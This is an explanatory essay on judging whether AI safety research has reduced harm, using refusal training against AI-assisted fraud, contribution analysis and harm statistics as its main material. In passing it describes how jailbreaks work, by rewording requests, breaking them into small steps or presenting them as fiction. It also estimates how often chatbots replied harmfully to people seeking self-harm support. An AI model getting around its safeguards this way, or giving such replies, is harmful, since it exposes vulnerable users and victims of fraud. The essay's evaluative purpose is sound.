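# How to judge whether AI safety research has reduced harm

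## What it would mean for AI safety research to have reduced harm

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. It has reduced harm if fewer people got hurt, or people got hurt less badly, than if the research had not existed. Researchers at universities, non-profit groups and AI companies mostly report their results as papers, test scores, or techniques that a company has adopted. None of these is itself a reduction in harm, because a method may go unused, or may fail to prevent harm even when a company uses it.

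One modest-looking claim is that research on refusals has reduced AI-assisted fraud. Developers have trained chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to decline some requests, including open requests to write a scam. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the yearly tally from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, because the FBI had never counted such complaints before, iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI also thinks the number may be too low, according to the same article.

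AI safety research has reduced harm if there is less harm than there would have been without the research, or without the safeguard that came out of it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and a rise in harm doesn't show that they failed. For example, losses to investment fraud of every kind, with or without AI, rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, when chatbots that refuse harmful requests were already in wide use. Those refusals may still have reduced fraud, if losses would otherwise have risen further.

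### From a finding to a victim

The steps by which research is supposed to reduce harm form a results chain. For refusals and fraud it runs like this:

1. Finding: researchers learn that a language model trained on examples of declined requests will also decline similar requests it has never seen.
2. Technique: they turn this into a procedure that other people can repeat.
3. Adoption: a company uses the procedure on a model that it sells.
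4. Model behaviour: the model declines requests from actual scammers, and not only the test prompts.
5. User behaviour: the scammers give up or do worse work, instead of rewording the request or going elsewhere.
6. Harm: fewer people lose money, or they lose less.

In the fraud example, the first problem arises at model behaviour, because scammers seldom ask for a scam outright. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ring, very likely based in Cambodia, that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for people who had already been scammed. Its members most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes in the style of a lawyer. Another ring ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. It used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, fix its website and review its financial accounts. A message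 to be translated gives a model trained to refuse harmful requests little evidence of a scam. ChatGPT also fulfilled some more suspicious requests, including for fake bar-association membership cards. OpenAI responded to both rings by banning their accounts, which is a separate safeguard from training the model to refuse.

A refusal can also work as intended and still prevent no harm. The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned for help editing status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. This is called displacement: harm moves to another tool or method when the first is blocked. It is only one case, and it involves propaganda, not fraud. But OpenAI could detect it only because the user returned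 to the same chatbot, and most people whose requests are refused have no reason to come back and reveal what they did next.

The last link is limited because refusals can remove at most the harm that the AI would have added. That harm depends largely on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other tools available. Michael Flossman, who leads threat intelligence engineering at OpenAI, told reporters that in the cases the company had disrupted it saw "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*. If that holds for fraud generally, even perfect refusals would save victims only a small part of what they lose. In the dating scam, OpenAI thought that targeted advertising on social media was largely responsible for drawing people in. The scammers' messages suggested that they had hundreds of targets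 at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but the company could not verify these figures.

Changes in harm are hard to observe, so people report on earlier steps between research and harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) cites consistent refusals by OpenAI's models as progress against cyber operations. A refusal rate is a proxy measure, used in place of harm because it is easier to measure, and it can improve while harm stays the same.

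### The safeguards and the tests

A safeguard is a measure that developers build into or around an AI system to prevent harm. The safeguard in the fraud example is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. They usually do this after the model's main training, by showing it good responses or rewarding it for producing them.

Defences against jailbreaks protect the other safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a harmful request presented as fiction. Developers train the model to resist known attacks, or add separate filters that check its inputs and outputs.

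Evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An evaluation reduces harm only when somebody acts on the result, so its results chain has to include a decision. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

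### Two questions in one claim

The claim about fraud depends on whether the safeguard reduced harm and whether the research brought about the safeguard. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to both.

Judging whether chatbots' refusals reduce harm means comparing a world in which chatbots refuse with the same world in which they comply, regardless of where the refusals came from. Judging whether safety research reduced harm means comparing the actual world with one in which the researchers had worked on something else. Companies in that world might have trained their models to refuse anyway, to avoid news stories about their products writing scams.

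Estimates of how much harm the research prevented can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that refusals stop scammers from taking $50 million a year. If no company would ever have trained models to refuse without the research, the research prevents $50 million in losses every year. If companies would have done so two years later anyway, it prevented $100 million in total. If they would have done so in the same month, it prevented nothing, however well the refusals work. It also prevented nothing if the refusals depended on the research but scammers get around them.

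Attribution means saying how much of an observed change is due to one cause. For safety research, this requires answering both questions and usually also judging how to divide credit among several lines of work that contributed to the same technique. Where no experiment is possible, evaluators of public programmes often settle for contribution analysis, a weaker approach in which they test the results chain and its rival explanations step by step.

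### Why the claim is hard to test

Fraud losses rise and fall for many reasons. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team and its partner banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take in 3,900 incidents. Agents warned 3,780 people that they were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes, which 78% of them had not realised, and the bureau estimates that the warnings saved them about $226 million. Joint operations with Indian police led to about 175 arrests. According to WPTV, OpenAI officials found that people use ChatGPT to identify scams three times as often as to create them. If losses fell next year, refusal training would be one possible explanation. It would be less well documented than the FBI's warnings, whose recipients are known, because no one can identify the people whom a chatbot's refusal spared.

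It is also not obvious what to count. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing, where criminals pose as a trusted sender, fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, but the losses reported in them rose more than elevenfold, from $19 million to $216 million. Identifying which complaints involve AI is also difficult, because that information often has to come from the victim. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. A person who never suspects the voice will not tell the FBI that AI was involved, and Bengio and colleagues add that embarrassment keeps many people and institutions from reporting such fraud at all.

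Companies hold the evidence about whether they adopted a piece of safety research, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. An outsider trying to trace a safeguard back to a paper can see the paper and the later product, but usually can't see how or why the developer chose the technique.

Adversaries adapt to safeguards, so measurements of a safeguard's effectiveness become outdated. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps, and safeguards are easier to remove from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A measurement may also have overstated a safeguard's effectiveness from the start. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness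 or risk in real-world use.

Catastrophes pose a different problem, because much of the field works to prevent events that have not happened. Suppose that the yearly chance of some AI catastrophe is 1%, and that a safeguard cuts it to 0.5%. That would be an enormous achievement, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would only rise from about 90% to about 95%. A decade without one is therefore very weak evidence that the safeguard worked, and equally weak evidence that it was unnecessary. For this kind of harm, the case that research helped has to rest on the earlier links of the chain and on a model of how the catastrophe would come about.

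### How much of the evidence concerns people

Evidence is scarce partly because it is hard to get and partly because researchers seldom look for it. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the main-track papers that ten leading conferences (four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics) accepted from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 69,290 had usable abstracts. They asked whether safety research addresses harm to Black people and found that no safety paper's abstract named Black communities, but their coding is also relevant to harm to people in general.

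A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers by main focus. A second pass kept only the 2,182 papers for which safety was a primary or equal goal. The model then recorded whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. It found such a mention in 246 of the safety papers, or 11.3%, compared with 77.8% of 4,226 ethics papers. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, but the share that mentions harm to people hardly changed.

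Under the coding rule, a paper did not count if it referred only to "harmful content" in general or only to catastrophic risk. Someone who works on preventing extinction might fairly object that extinction is a harm to people. But only 28 papers are mainly about the subjects closest to catastrophe (dangerous capabilities, deceptive models, control of untrustworthy models, biological risk), so counting all of them would raise the share to at most 12.6%. Other papers may mention catastrophe in passing, but the published figures don't include a count of them.

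Nor does 11.3% mean that one safety paper in nine measured harm. It counts mentions. For measurement, the better guide is the kind of evidence that each paper used:

| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A paper could fall under several of these headings, so some of the 93.8% that used automated metrics may also have used other methods. The small percentages amount to roughly 24 papers with a study of people, 17 that drew on a deployed system and nine with an audit, out of 2,182 papers, and they include work on any population and any topic. In a separate item on vocabulary, 37% of safety abstracts framed no harm. At least half of all safety abstracts must therefore describe something going wrong, such as an attack or a harmful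 output, without mentioning anyone it happens to.

Harm to people comes up in 2% of papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), 8% of those on safeguards, 17% of those on alignment training (which tries to make models behave as their developers intend), and 22% of those on red-teaming (in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses).

These figures are approximate. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition of safety that classifies most work on bias and privacy as ethics, which by itself lowers the safety share. They read no full texts and excluded preprints, workshops and company reports, so they would have missed a threat report like OpenAI's. A second language model gave the same harm label as the first for 85% of papers. Correcting for these limitations still seems unlikely to raise the number of papers on deployed systems from 17 to several hundred.

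There are also few experiments on uplift, which is how much a model helps a person who means harm, beyond what search engines and ordinary software already offer. Such experiments would test one of the weakest links in the fraud example, but the review in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found a "concerning lack" of studies that measure uplift. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to track something similar, but their tasks and criteria differ so much that nobody can compare the results.

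### A dispute over the record

In April 2026 the question came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has sent many people into AI safety. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, took back a sceptical article he had written as a journalist in 2015 and praised the people who had committed their careers to AI early. One of them founded Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group, and another now shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

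One commenter, a self-described outsider, granted that AI safety researchers had foreseen the importance of AI, but asked what they had changed. The commenter couldn't name a breakthrough from Redwood or the much older Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and thought any company trying to sell a reliable product would have done such work anyway. The commenter thought companies would have paid for interpretability too, because customers don't want a black box.

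Another commenter answered by listing better-staffed government safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, non-profit research groups, training programmes that bring talented people into the field, and policy advocacy. A third pointed out that this did not address the objection, because every item was an intermediate step and none showed that the same thing would not have happened anyway.

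The list's author conceded some of this, agreeing that any single example raises hard questions about what would have happened otherwise. But the author argued that some of these things would not otherwise have happened and others would have happened later, which is worth something. Redwood's work on control, meaning methods for using an AI system safely even if it is untrustworthy, was probably an example. As for the end of the chain, AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could yet have prevented one.

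That last answer is reasonable for catastrophes, but it does not cover fraud, where people are losing money now and a safeguard could already have made a difference. The sceptic's claim that "companies would have done it anyway" needs as much evidence as the opposite claim, and the commenter offered only an argument from incentives. Somebody did compare how often other researchers cited each company's interpretability papers with an outside rating of the company's safety. That comparison provides evidence about the first links of the chain, but very little about harm.

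The participant who wrote the list had also allowed that safety work can do indirect harm, most commonly by speeding up AI development. Another participant thought this was a stronger criticism than the sceptic's. Early safety thinkers helped interest the founders of leading AI companies in the technology, and may have made the race to build it start sooner and run faster. If so, the field as a whole could have increased harm, even if every safeguard it produced works.

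## Setting out the claim and testing it link by link

Government auditors faced the problem of attribution long before AI safety researchers did. A ministry can often count the jobs that appear after it launches an employment programme, but it can seldom show that the programme created them. John Mayne developed contribution analysis while working on problems of this kind at Canada's Office of the Auditor General, according to BCcampus' *Contribution analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook. Public managers now had to account for results, and *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2001) set out steps for building a credible account of what their programme had added.

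At first he wanted only to get more out of monitoring data that managers already had, and he accepted that an experiment was the best way to establish causes, as Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire recount in *Contribution Analysis Applied* (2011). He later recommended the method for evaluating complex programmes where an experiment is impossible or impractical, as it is for much safety research.

Mayne expected a programme to be one cause among several. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) gives the hypothetical example of a region where girls' test scores rise two years after an organisation starts training teachers to support girls' education. A nearby garment factory has also closed, so girls who used to work there have their afternoons free. One part of the new teaching, about the opportunities that education opens up, works only because the girls now have time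 to absorb it. Neither the training nor the closure would have produced that part of the improvement alone, so it makes little sense to ask which one did. The training is a contributory cause, meaning an essential part of a set of causes that together were enough to produce the result. A safety paper can hardly be more than a contributory cause, since a company also needs spare engineers and a reason to act on the paper.

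Befani and Mayne give four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed:

1. Plausibility: there is a reasoned account of how the programme should produce its results. Evaluators call this a theory of change. It consists of the results chain and the assumptions that must hold for each step to lead to the next.
2. Fidelity: people carried out the programme as the theory describes.
3. Verification: the expected results occurred, and the assumptions held.
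4. Other influences: evaluators have looked at what else could have produced the results, and have either shown that it mattered little or given it its place in the account.

The forum commenter who listed new institutes, evaluators and training programmes gave evidence for the first two conditions, but the commenter who objected was asking about the last two.

### Six steps and an invented filter

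An invented example shows how the method works. In March, a university group publishes a paper showing that a small language model can recognise requests for help with fraud, even disguised ones, if its training examples include disguised requests. The group releases its code and its examples, sorted into 31 kinds of fraud. In November, a company that sells a chatbot announces a filter that blocks such requests.

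Step 1 is to set out the claim. "Filter research has reduced fraud" is too loose to test. A better version is that the March paper contributed to the company's filter, and that the filter reduced the money that scammers using this chatbot took from victims. Evaluators also decide how sure they need to be. A foundation renewing a small grant can act on weaker evidence than a legislature that wants to make filters compulsory.

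Evaluators then check whether a contribution of the expected size is plausible. A filter on one chatbot, for example, is unlikely to visibly reduce national fraud losses. If an important contribution isn't plausible, Mayne advised evaluators to reconsider whether further work on cause and effect is worth doing.

In step 2, evaluators write out the theory of change. For each link they record what has to hold, and what else could explain the same observation:

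| Link | Assumption | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding to technique | Other engineers can build a working filter from the published code | Such filters already worked, and the paper described common practice |
| Technique to adoption | The company's engineers read the paper and used it | They built their own filter after a newspaper exposed scams written with the chatbot |
| Adoption to model behaviour | The filter catches what real scammers type, as well as test requests | A new model, released the same month, refuses more requests without the filter |
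| Model behaviour to user behaviour | Blocked scammers give up or do worse work | Their accounts went quiet because police raided the ring |
| User behaviour to harm | Scammers without the chatbot take less money | Banks began to delay suspicious transfers |

Mayne advised testing competing theories of how a programme works at the links where they differ. A sceptic who thinks that fear of bad publicity drives everything the company does can accept the first row of the table and most of the last three. The disagreement is about adoption, so the evaluators should examine that link most closely.

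Step 3 is to gather existing evidence about the results, the assumptions and the other influences. In the example, two other groups have rebuilt the filter from the published code. The company's documentation cites the March paper in a list of 40 works. A newspaper did report in February on scams written with the chatbot.

In step 4, the evaluators assemble the story and look for its weak points. The link from finding to technique is strong. The citation shows that somebody at the company had heard of the paper by November, but it doesn't show that the paper changed the filter. There is no evidence about what scammers did after being blocked. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, recommends concentrating on the parts of the theory that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider is most likely to challenge, which he and a colleague call "causal hotspots".

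Step 5 is to collect new evidence about those weak points. The company lets the evaluators interview its engineers and read the history of its code. The evaluators find a working filter dated January, two months before the paper came out. In May, the engineers replaced its training examples with the researchers' examples. In the company's tests, the share of disguised requests that the filter caught rose from 40% to 70%. Most accounts that the filter blocked repeatedly have since become inactive, and the company doesn't know where their users went.

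In step 6, the evaluators revise the story. The January code rules out the paper as the reason the company built a filter, unless the engineers had seen an early draft. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) describes this check on dates as a straightforward way to discard an explanation, because a cause cannot come after its effect. The evaluators can still make the narrower claim that the researchers' examples made an existing filter better at recognising disguised requests. They still have no evidence about the victims. They can return to step 4 to look for some, or stop and say that their evidence goes no further than the filter.

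### How far the evidence reaches

Mayne borrowed a picture of three circles from other evaluators. A programme has direct control over what it produces, direct influence over the people it deals with, and only indirect influence over everything beyond them. The researchers in the example control their paper and code, and may directly influence engineers who read the paper or write to them with questions. Scammers and victims are in the outer circle, where many other things affect the result and the theory of change is usually least developed.

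The circles depend on whose work the evaluators are judging. The company controls the filter and directly influences its users, so it can support a claim about user behaviour more easily than the researchers can.

Mayne also distinguished three levels of contribution analysis, which depend on how much of the theory evaluators have checked. In a minimalist analysis, they develop the theory of change, confirm that the programme delivered its outputs, and assume the rest. In Mayne's example, evaluators can assume that people who have been vaccinated are immune, because earlier vaccination programmes have shown it. For the filter paper, a minimalist analysis supports the claim that researchers produced a technique that could reduce fraud. It would support a stronger claim only if earlier studies had shown that publishing such techniques reduces fraud.

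An analysis of direct influence adds evidence that the people the programme dealt with changed what they did, and that the programme was one of the causes. The May change to the filter's training examples is evidence of this kind, so the evaluators can say that the research helped to change the company's safeguard. They can also claim a reduction in fraud only if good evidence from elsewhere already links safeguards like this one to lower losses.

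An analysis of indirect influence follows the chain into the outer circle. The evaluators measure at least some of the later outcomes and test the assumptions behind them. If the evidence covers the key links all the way to the victims, they can say that the research contributed to reducing harm, but not that it was the only cause or how large its effect was.

Mayne allowed an analysis at this level to cover only some of the later outcomes, which could be abused. A developer could measure how many requests its filter blocks, call this indirect influence, and let readers assume that fewer people lost money. It is safer to name the last link the evidence supports. For the invented filter, that link is model behaviour, and only in the company's own tests.

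### Evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false

Contribution analysis has no rule for deciding how much weight to give a piece of evidence. Befani and Mayne took one from process tracing, a method that grew out of the study of historical events. Its users work out what traces a proposed cause would leave, then look for them.

In a hoop test, process tracers look for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. If the researchers' work improved the filter, somebody on the filter team must have had access to that work before the improvement. If nobody did, the claim is almost certainly false. Access alone is weak evidence for the claim, though, because engineers have access to thousands of papers they never use.

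Other evidence, called a smoking gun, is very unlikely to exist unless the claim is true. For example, the researchers might have misspelled one of their 31 category labels, and the company's file from May might contain the same misspelling in the same place. That would be hard to explain unless somebody had copied the researchers' file. If the misspelling were missing from the company's file, that would mean little, because a careful engineer might have corrected it.

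Itad (2018), a consultancy that evaluates development programmes, gives an example from finance. CDC, the British government's development finance institution, invested early in an African forestry fund, and other investors followed. The claim to test is that CDC's investment persuaded them. If the other investors had already been putting large sums into forestry, the claim would fail a hoop test. Minutes in which their investment committees linked the decision to CDC's presence would be a smoking gun. Interviews in which the investors praise CDC would be weaker evidence, because they may have reasons to exaggerate its influence.

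Evaluators can do this reasoning numerically with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. They need three numbers: how confident they were in the claim before seeing the evidence (the prior), how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false.

New confidence = (prior × chance of the evidence if true) ÷ [(prior × chance if true) + ((1 − prior) × chance if false)]

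For example, evaluators might start with a prior of 50% for the claim that the paper changed the company's filter. They then find an internal design note that discusses the researchers' examples. They judge that such a note would exist 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false. The probability that the claim is true and the note exists is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability that the note exists, whether or not the claim is true, is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. Their confidence in the claim therefore rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. If they had searched properly and found no such note, it would have fallen to 20%.

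Now suppose the evidence is a company blog post crediting academic research for the filter. Companies like to appear scientific, so this one might publish the post 80% of the time whether or not the paper had changed anything. The calculation becomes 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.4), and confidence stays at 50%. If the chance of the company publishing the post when the claim was false were 60% instead, confidence would rise to only 57%.

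Befani and Mayne argue that praise from people with a stake in a project is weak evidence, because they would probably have given it anyway. The same is true of researchers who say that a company used their work. It is much stronger evidence when an engineer admits to copying a method that the company advertises as its own invention.

Process tracers recognise two further tests. A straw in the wind is evidence that fits the claim and its rivals almost equally well. A doubly decisive test would confirm the claim and eliminate its rivals. The table shows how each kind of evidence changes a prior of 50%. The figures for the hoop test are from Itad's forestry example, and the others are illustrative.

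| Test | Chance of evidence if true | Chance if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 10% | 0.5% | 95% | 47% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

It is easy to misuse the arithmetic by choosing a poor prior. Evaluators who know nothing either way often start with 50%, which is high for a single paper in a field that now produces more than a thousand a year. With a prior of 5%, the design note would raise confidence to only 17%, and the shared misspelling to about 51%.

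Two pieces of evidence count separately only if they are independent. Two unrelated documents as good as the design note would together raise confidence from 50% to 94%, but a blog post and an interview with the person who wrote it are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

An evaluator should be less confident in the whole chain than in each link. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five links, with unrelated doubts about each, should be only 33% sure that all five hold. Befani and Mayne point out that a long chain can also strengthen the case. If evaluators observe every step of a detailed story, coincidence becomes a poor explanation because it would require many separate accidents. This argument is weaker when one rival explanation could account for several steps. For example, a newspaper scandal might lead a company to build a filter, test it on real scams and ban suspicious accounts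 without any influence from a research paper.

### Where the evidence could come from

For safety research, most of the useful traces are documents:

- System cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. A card can show that a safeguard existed at release, and sometimes what work it drew on. The company writes it for the public, so it is weaker evidence of why the company chose that safeguard.
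- Release notes, which record changes by date. They are useful for checking that a change came after the research that supposedly caused it.
- Citations. A citation in the description of how engineers built a filter is worth more than one in a long list of related work.
- Staff testimony, which can explain decisions that nobody wrote down. Befani and Mayne suggest questioning people in a way that makes them less likely to mention the programme. An interviewer could ask an engineer what led to the filter, without naming the paper, and see whether it comes up.
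- Dated code, which can show what engineers changed, when they changed it, and occasionally whose work they copied. Outsiders can rarely see it for a commercial model.

Evaluators have traced research through documents before. In *Evaluating the Impact of the U.S. National Toxicology Program*, Xie, Holmgren and colleagues (2016) followed the programme's research on hexavalent chromium, a toxic form of the metal. They counted how often outsiders viewed or requested the research, analysed its citations, and searched legal and news databases for related changes in law or regulation. A similar search could connect safety evaluations with new AI laws. But they did not look for outcomes beyond regulation, and a stricter limit on a toxic substance does not by itself show that fewer people fell ill.

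Counting documents is less informative than reading them. Ton reports that most of the campaign groups in a Dutch government programme relied on tallies, such as the number of laws changed or publications produced. An official at the government's evaluation office said he would have learned more from an account of how the campaigning had worked and what had got in its way. A safety group that reports only 30 papers and four citations in system cards likewise doesn't tell its funders how its research made a difference or what got in its way.

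### Objections to the method

Contribution analysis starts from an account in which the programme worked, so an evaluator may look only for evidence that confirms it. Mayne's early wording added to this risk. In a passage that Dybdal and colleagues quote, he proposed that evaluators "present the best case possible" for attribution from the available evidence.

Dybdal and colleagues worked at a consultancy that had applied the method to two Danish social programmes, and they openly described what went wrong. One programme aimed to reduce behavioural problems in children. The other withheld benefit payments from parents who disobeyed an order, such as one to make sure their child went to school. The evaluators had listed rival explanations, including the possibility that the child's behaviour had nothing to do with parenting, but their final reports gave little attention to evidence for them.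 The teams had found it hard to put these explanations in testable form, and the clients' expectations made doing so a low priority. Children in the first programme did improve, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have improved anyway. A foundation that pays for an evaluation of its own safety grants could easily get the same kind of report.

Mayne (2019), in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, replied that a robust theory of change guards against bias, and that the opinions of people involved in a programme are not central to a contribution claim. He also argued that outside causes play a limited role in reaching such a claim. That is reasonable in the school example, where learning that the factory closure helped does not weaken the claim that the training helped too. It is less reasonable when the rival explanation is that a company would have built the same safeguard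 anyway, so evaluators of safety research need to give outside causes more weight than Mayne did.

A theory of change can also be detailed but wrong, so it is safer for evaluators to write down what would count against the claim before they open the files. Itad recommends having people who know the case challenge the evaluators' probabilities, where possible before data collection. In the invented filter example, one of them should be someone who thinks the paper was irrelevant.

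Other critics, cited by Itad, object that evaluators using the method often reduce the causal process to a list of assumptions that they never test. Others say the method comes with too little guidance on how to get from observations to a verdict. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges uncertainty about what the method involves, which claims it supports and how to judge its quality.

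The fullest review of contribution analysis is *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), by two of the three people who described the Danish cases. It covers 53 publications, 20 by Mayne and 33 by other people in ten evaluation journals. Nielsen and Lemire found that over the past decade evaluators had improved the method's techniques and clarified its basis for causal claims. They also repeat another scholar's suggestion that some evaluations are contribution analysis "only in name". Doing it properly takes a lot of work, and two experienced users quoted in the review could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions at a time.

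Nielsen and Lemire respond with sensible draft quality standards that would require evaluators to explain which links they chose to test and why, test rival explanations openly, and revise the theory in light of what they find. The review covers specialist journals and leaves out most reports written for clients, so it cannot show how common the poor work is.

The hardest objection to answer is that the method does not measure the size of an effect. We can be 95% sure that a paper contributed to a filter even if its contribution barely mattered. Ton and colleagues accept that Bayesian updating measures confidence and not size, except in special cases. They also explain why size can be impossible to state. If two organisations each provide something a project would fail without, both can claim the whole result, or neither can claim any of it. Adding up such claims across many projects counts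 the same benefit several times.

Ton argues that evaluators pay too much attention to net effects and would learn more by studying how change came about. That may be good advice for a programme manager, but it is less useful to a funder choosing between safety research and something else, who needs at least a rough idea of how much harm each would prevent.

Where the causes can be separated, Ton and colleagues recommend a plausible range instead of a single figure. They describe an evaluation of a business support programme in Ethiopia. The evaluators used a survey to compare supported firms with others, which gave a low and a high estimate of the change in profits. They based a second estimate on the firms' own judgements of how much the support had helped. They also used case studies to check whether the firms' suppliers had improved because of the programme, and found benefits in only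 some sectors. They then used the low and high figures in a model of the Ethiopian economy, for those sectors only, to get a range for the number of jobs created. The evaluators could not fully rule out that the programme had picked firms that were already doing better.

The same approach would work for the invented filter, given the data. Suppose the researchers' examples led it to block 2,000 scammers whom the January version would have missed. Without the chatbot, each would have taken between $500 and $2,000 less from victims, but between half and nine-tenths of them switched to another chatbot. In that case, the examples prevented between $100,000 and $2 million in losses. Even if the evaluators learned exactly how many scammers had switched, the high estimate would be four times the low one.

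## Measuring the harm

Estimating prevented losses requires measuring harm, and "AI-assisted fraud" is too vague to measure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template with four blanks: who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For fraud, the question might be how many American adults who receive messages from scammers using a chatbot lose money per calendar year.

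Whether research appears to have reduced harm can depend on whose harm we count, over what period, and in what unit. If scammers respond to a filter by targeting Indonesians instead of Americans, the filter will look like a success if we count only American victims. A count that stops one month after the filter's launch will miss scammers who need two months to get around it. The choice between counting complaints and losses matters too, because phishing complaints to the FBI fell between 2023 and 2025 while the losses in them rose.

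### More harm in total, less per use

Mengesha and colleagues applied their template to chatbots and self-harm. They wanted to know how many conversations involved an American seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. Nobody publishes that number, so they estimated it from other figures. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published test results, from which they estimated that ChatGPT's replies were undesirable 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. They assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way and used web traffic to scale up the estimate to include them.

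| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | down by 44% |

Someone planning crisis services needs the second row, because more people received harmful replies, while someone judging the safeguards needs the third. At the 2024 rate, the 12 million conversations of 2025 would have produced 7.2 million harmful replies, 3.2 million more than the estimate.

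The levels are probably too high. OpenAI's test used conversations it considered challenging, and chatbots presumably do better on ordinary ones. The levels also count bad replies, and nobody knows how many of those led to an injury. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their inputs, the probability that exposure had risen while the harm rate fell was only 59%. There was a 10% chance that the rate had risen, and in the remaining cases the data were inconclusive.

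A falling rate can mislead as well. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, including 1,000 scammers, and 50 million more people then join for help with homework. The share of users who are scammers falls by 98%, but their victims are no better off. Mengesha and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only conversations in which the harm could occur.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, used a much broader denominator. It combined public incidents, lawsuits, account bans and other company figures into one index, and users, messages, computation and business spending into another. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two data series. But spending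 and computation are poor measures of how often anyone could have come to harm, and Trout and colleagues call the incident index weak. Their only comparison within a single company was between OpenAI's moderation figures and messages to ChatGPT, and that ratio fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

Calculating a rate of deliberate harm requires the number of attempted attacks, which may be impossible to estimate even roughly because attackers don't identify themselves and victims seldom report failed attacks. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify the trend in either.

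### Incident databases

Most public counts of AI harm come from databases of news stories. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues used it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news articles with a language model. It held 9,218 incidents. An event enters a database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises AI's part in it, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it under its rules. If half of the remaining events passed each of these six steps, the database would contain one in 64 events.

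Incident databases are most likely to capture sudden, shocking events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely gives journalists anything to report. The databases also over-represent large English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

When journalists pay more attention to a harm, it looks more common. In aviation, news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). The self-harm case shows how much this can distort a count. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

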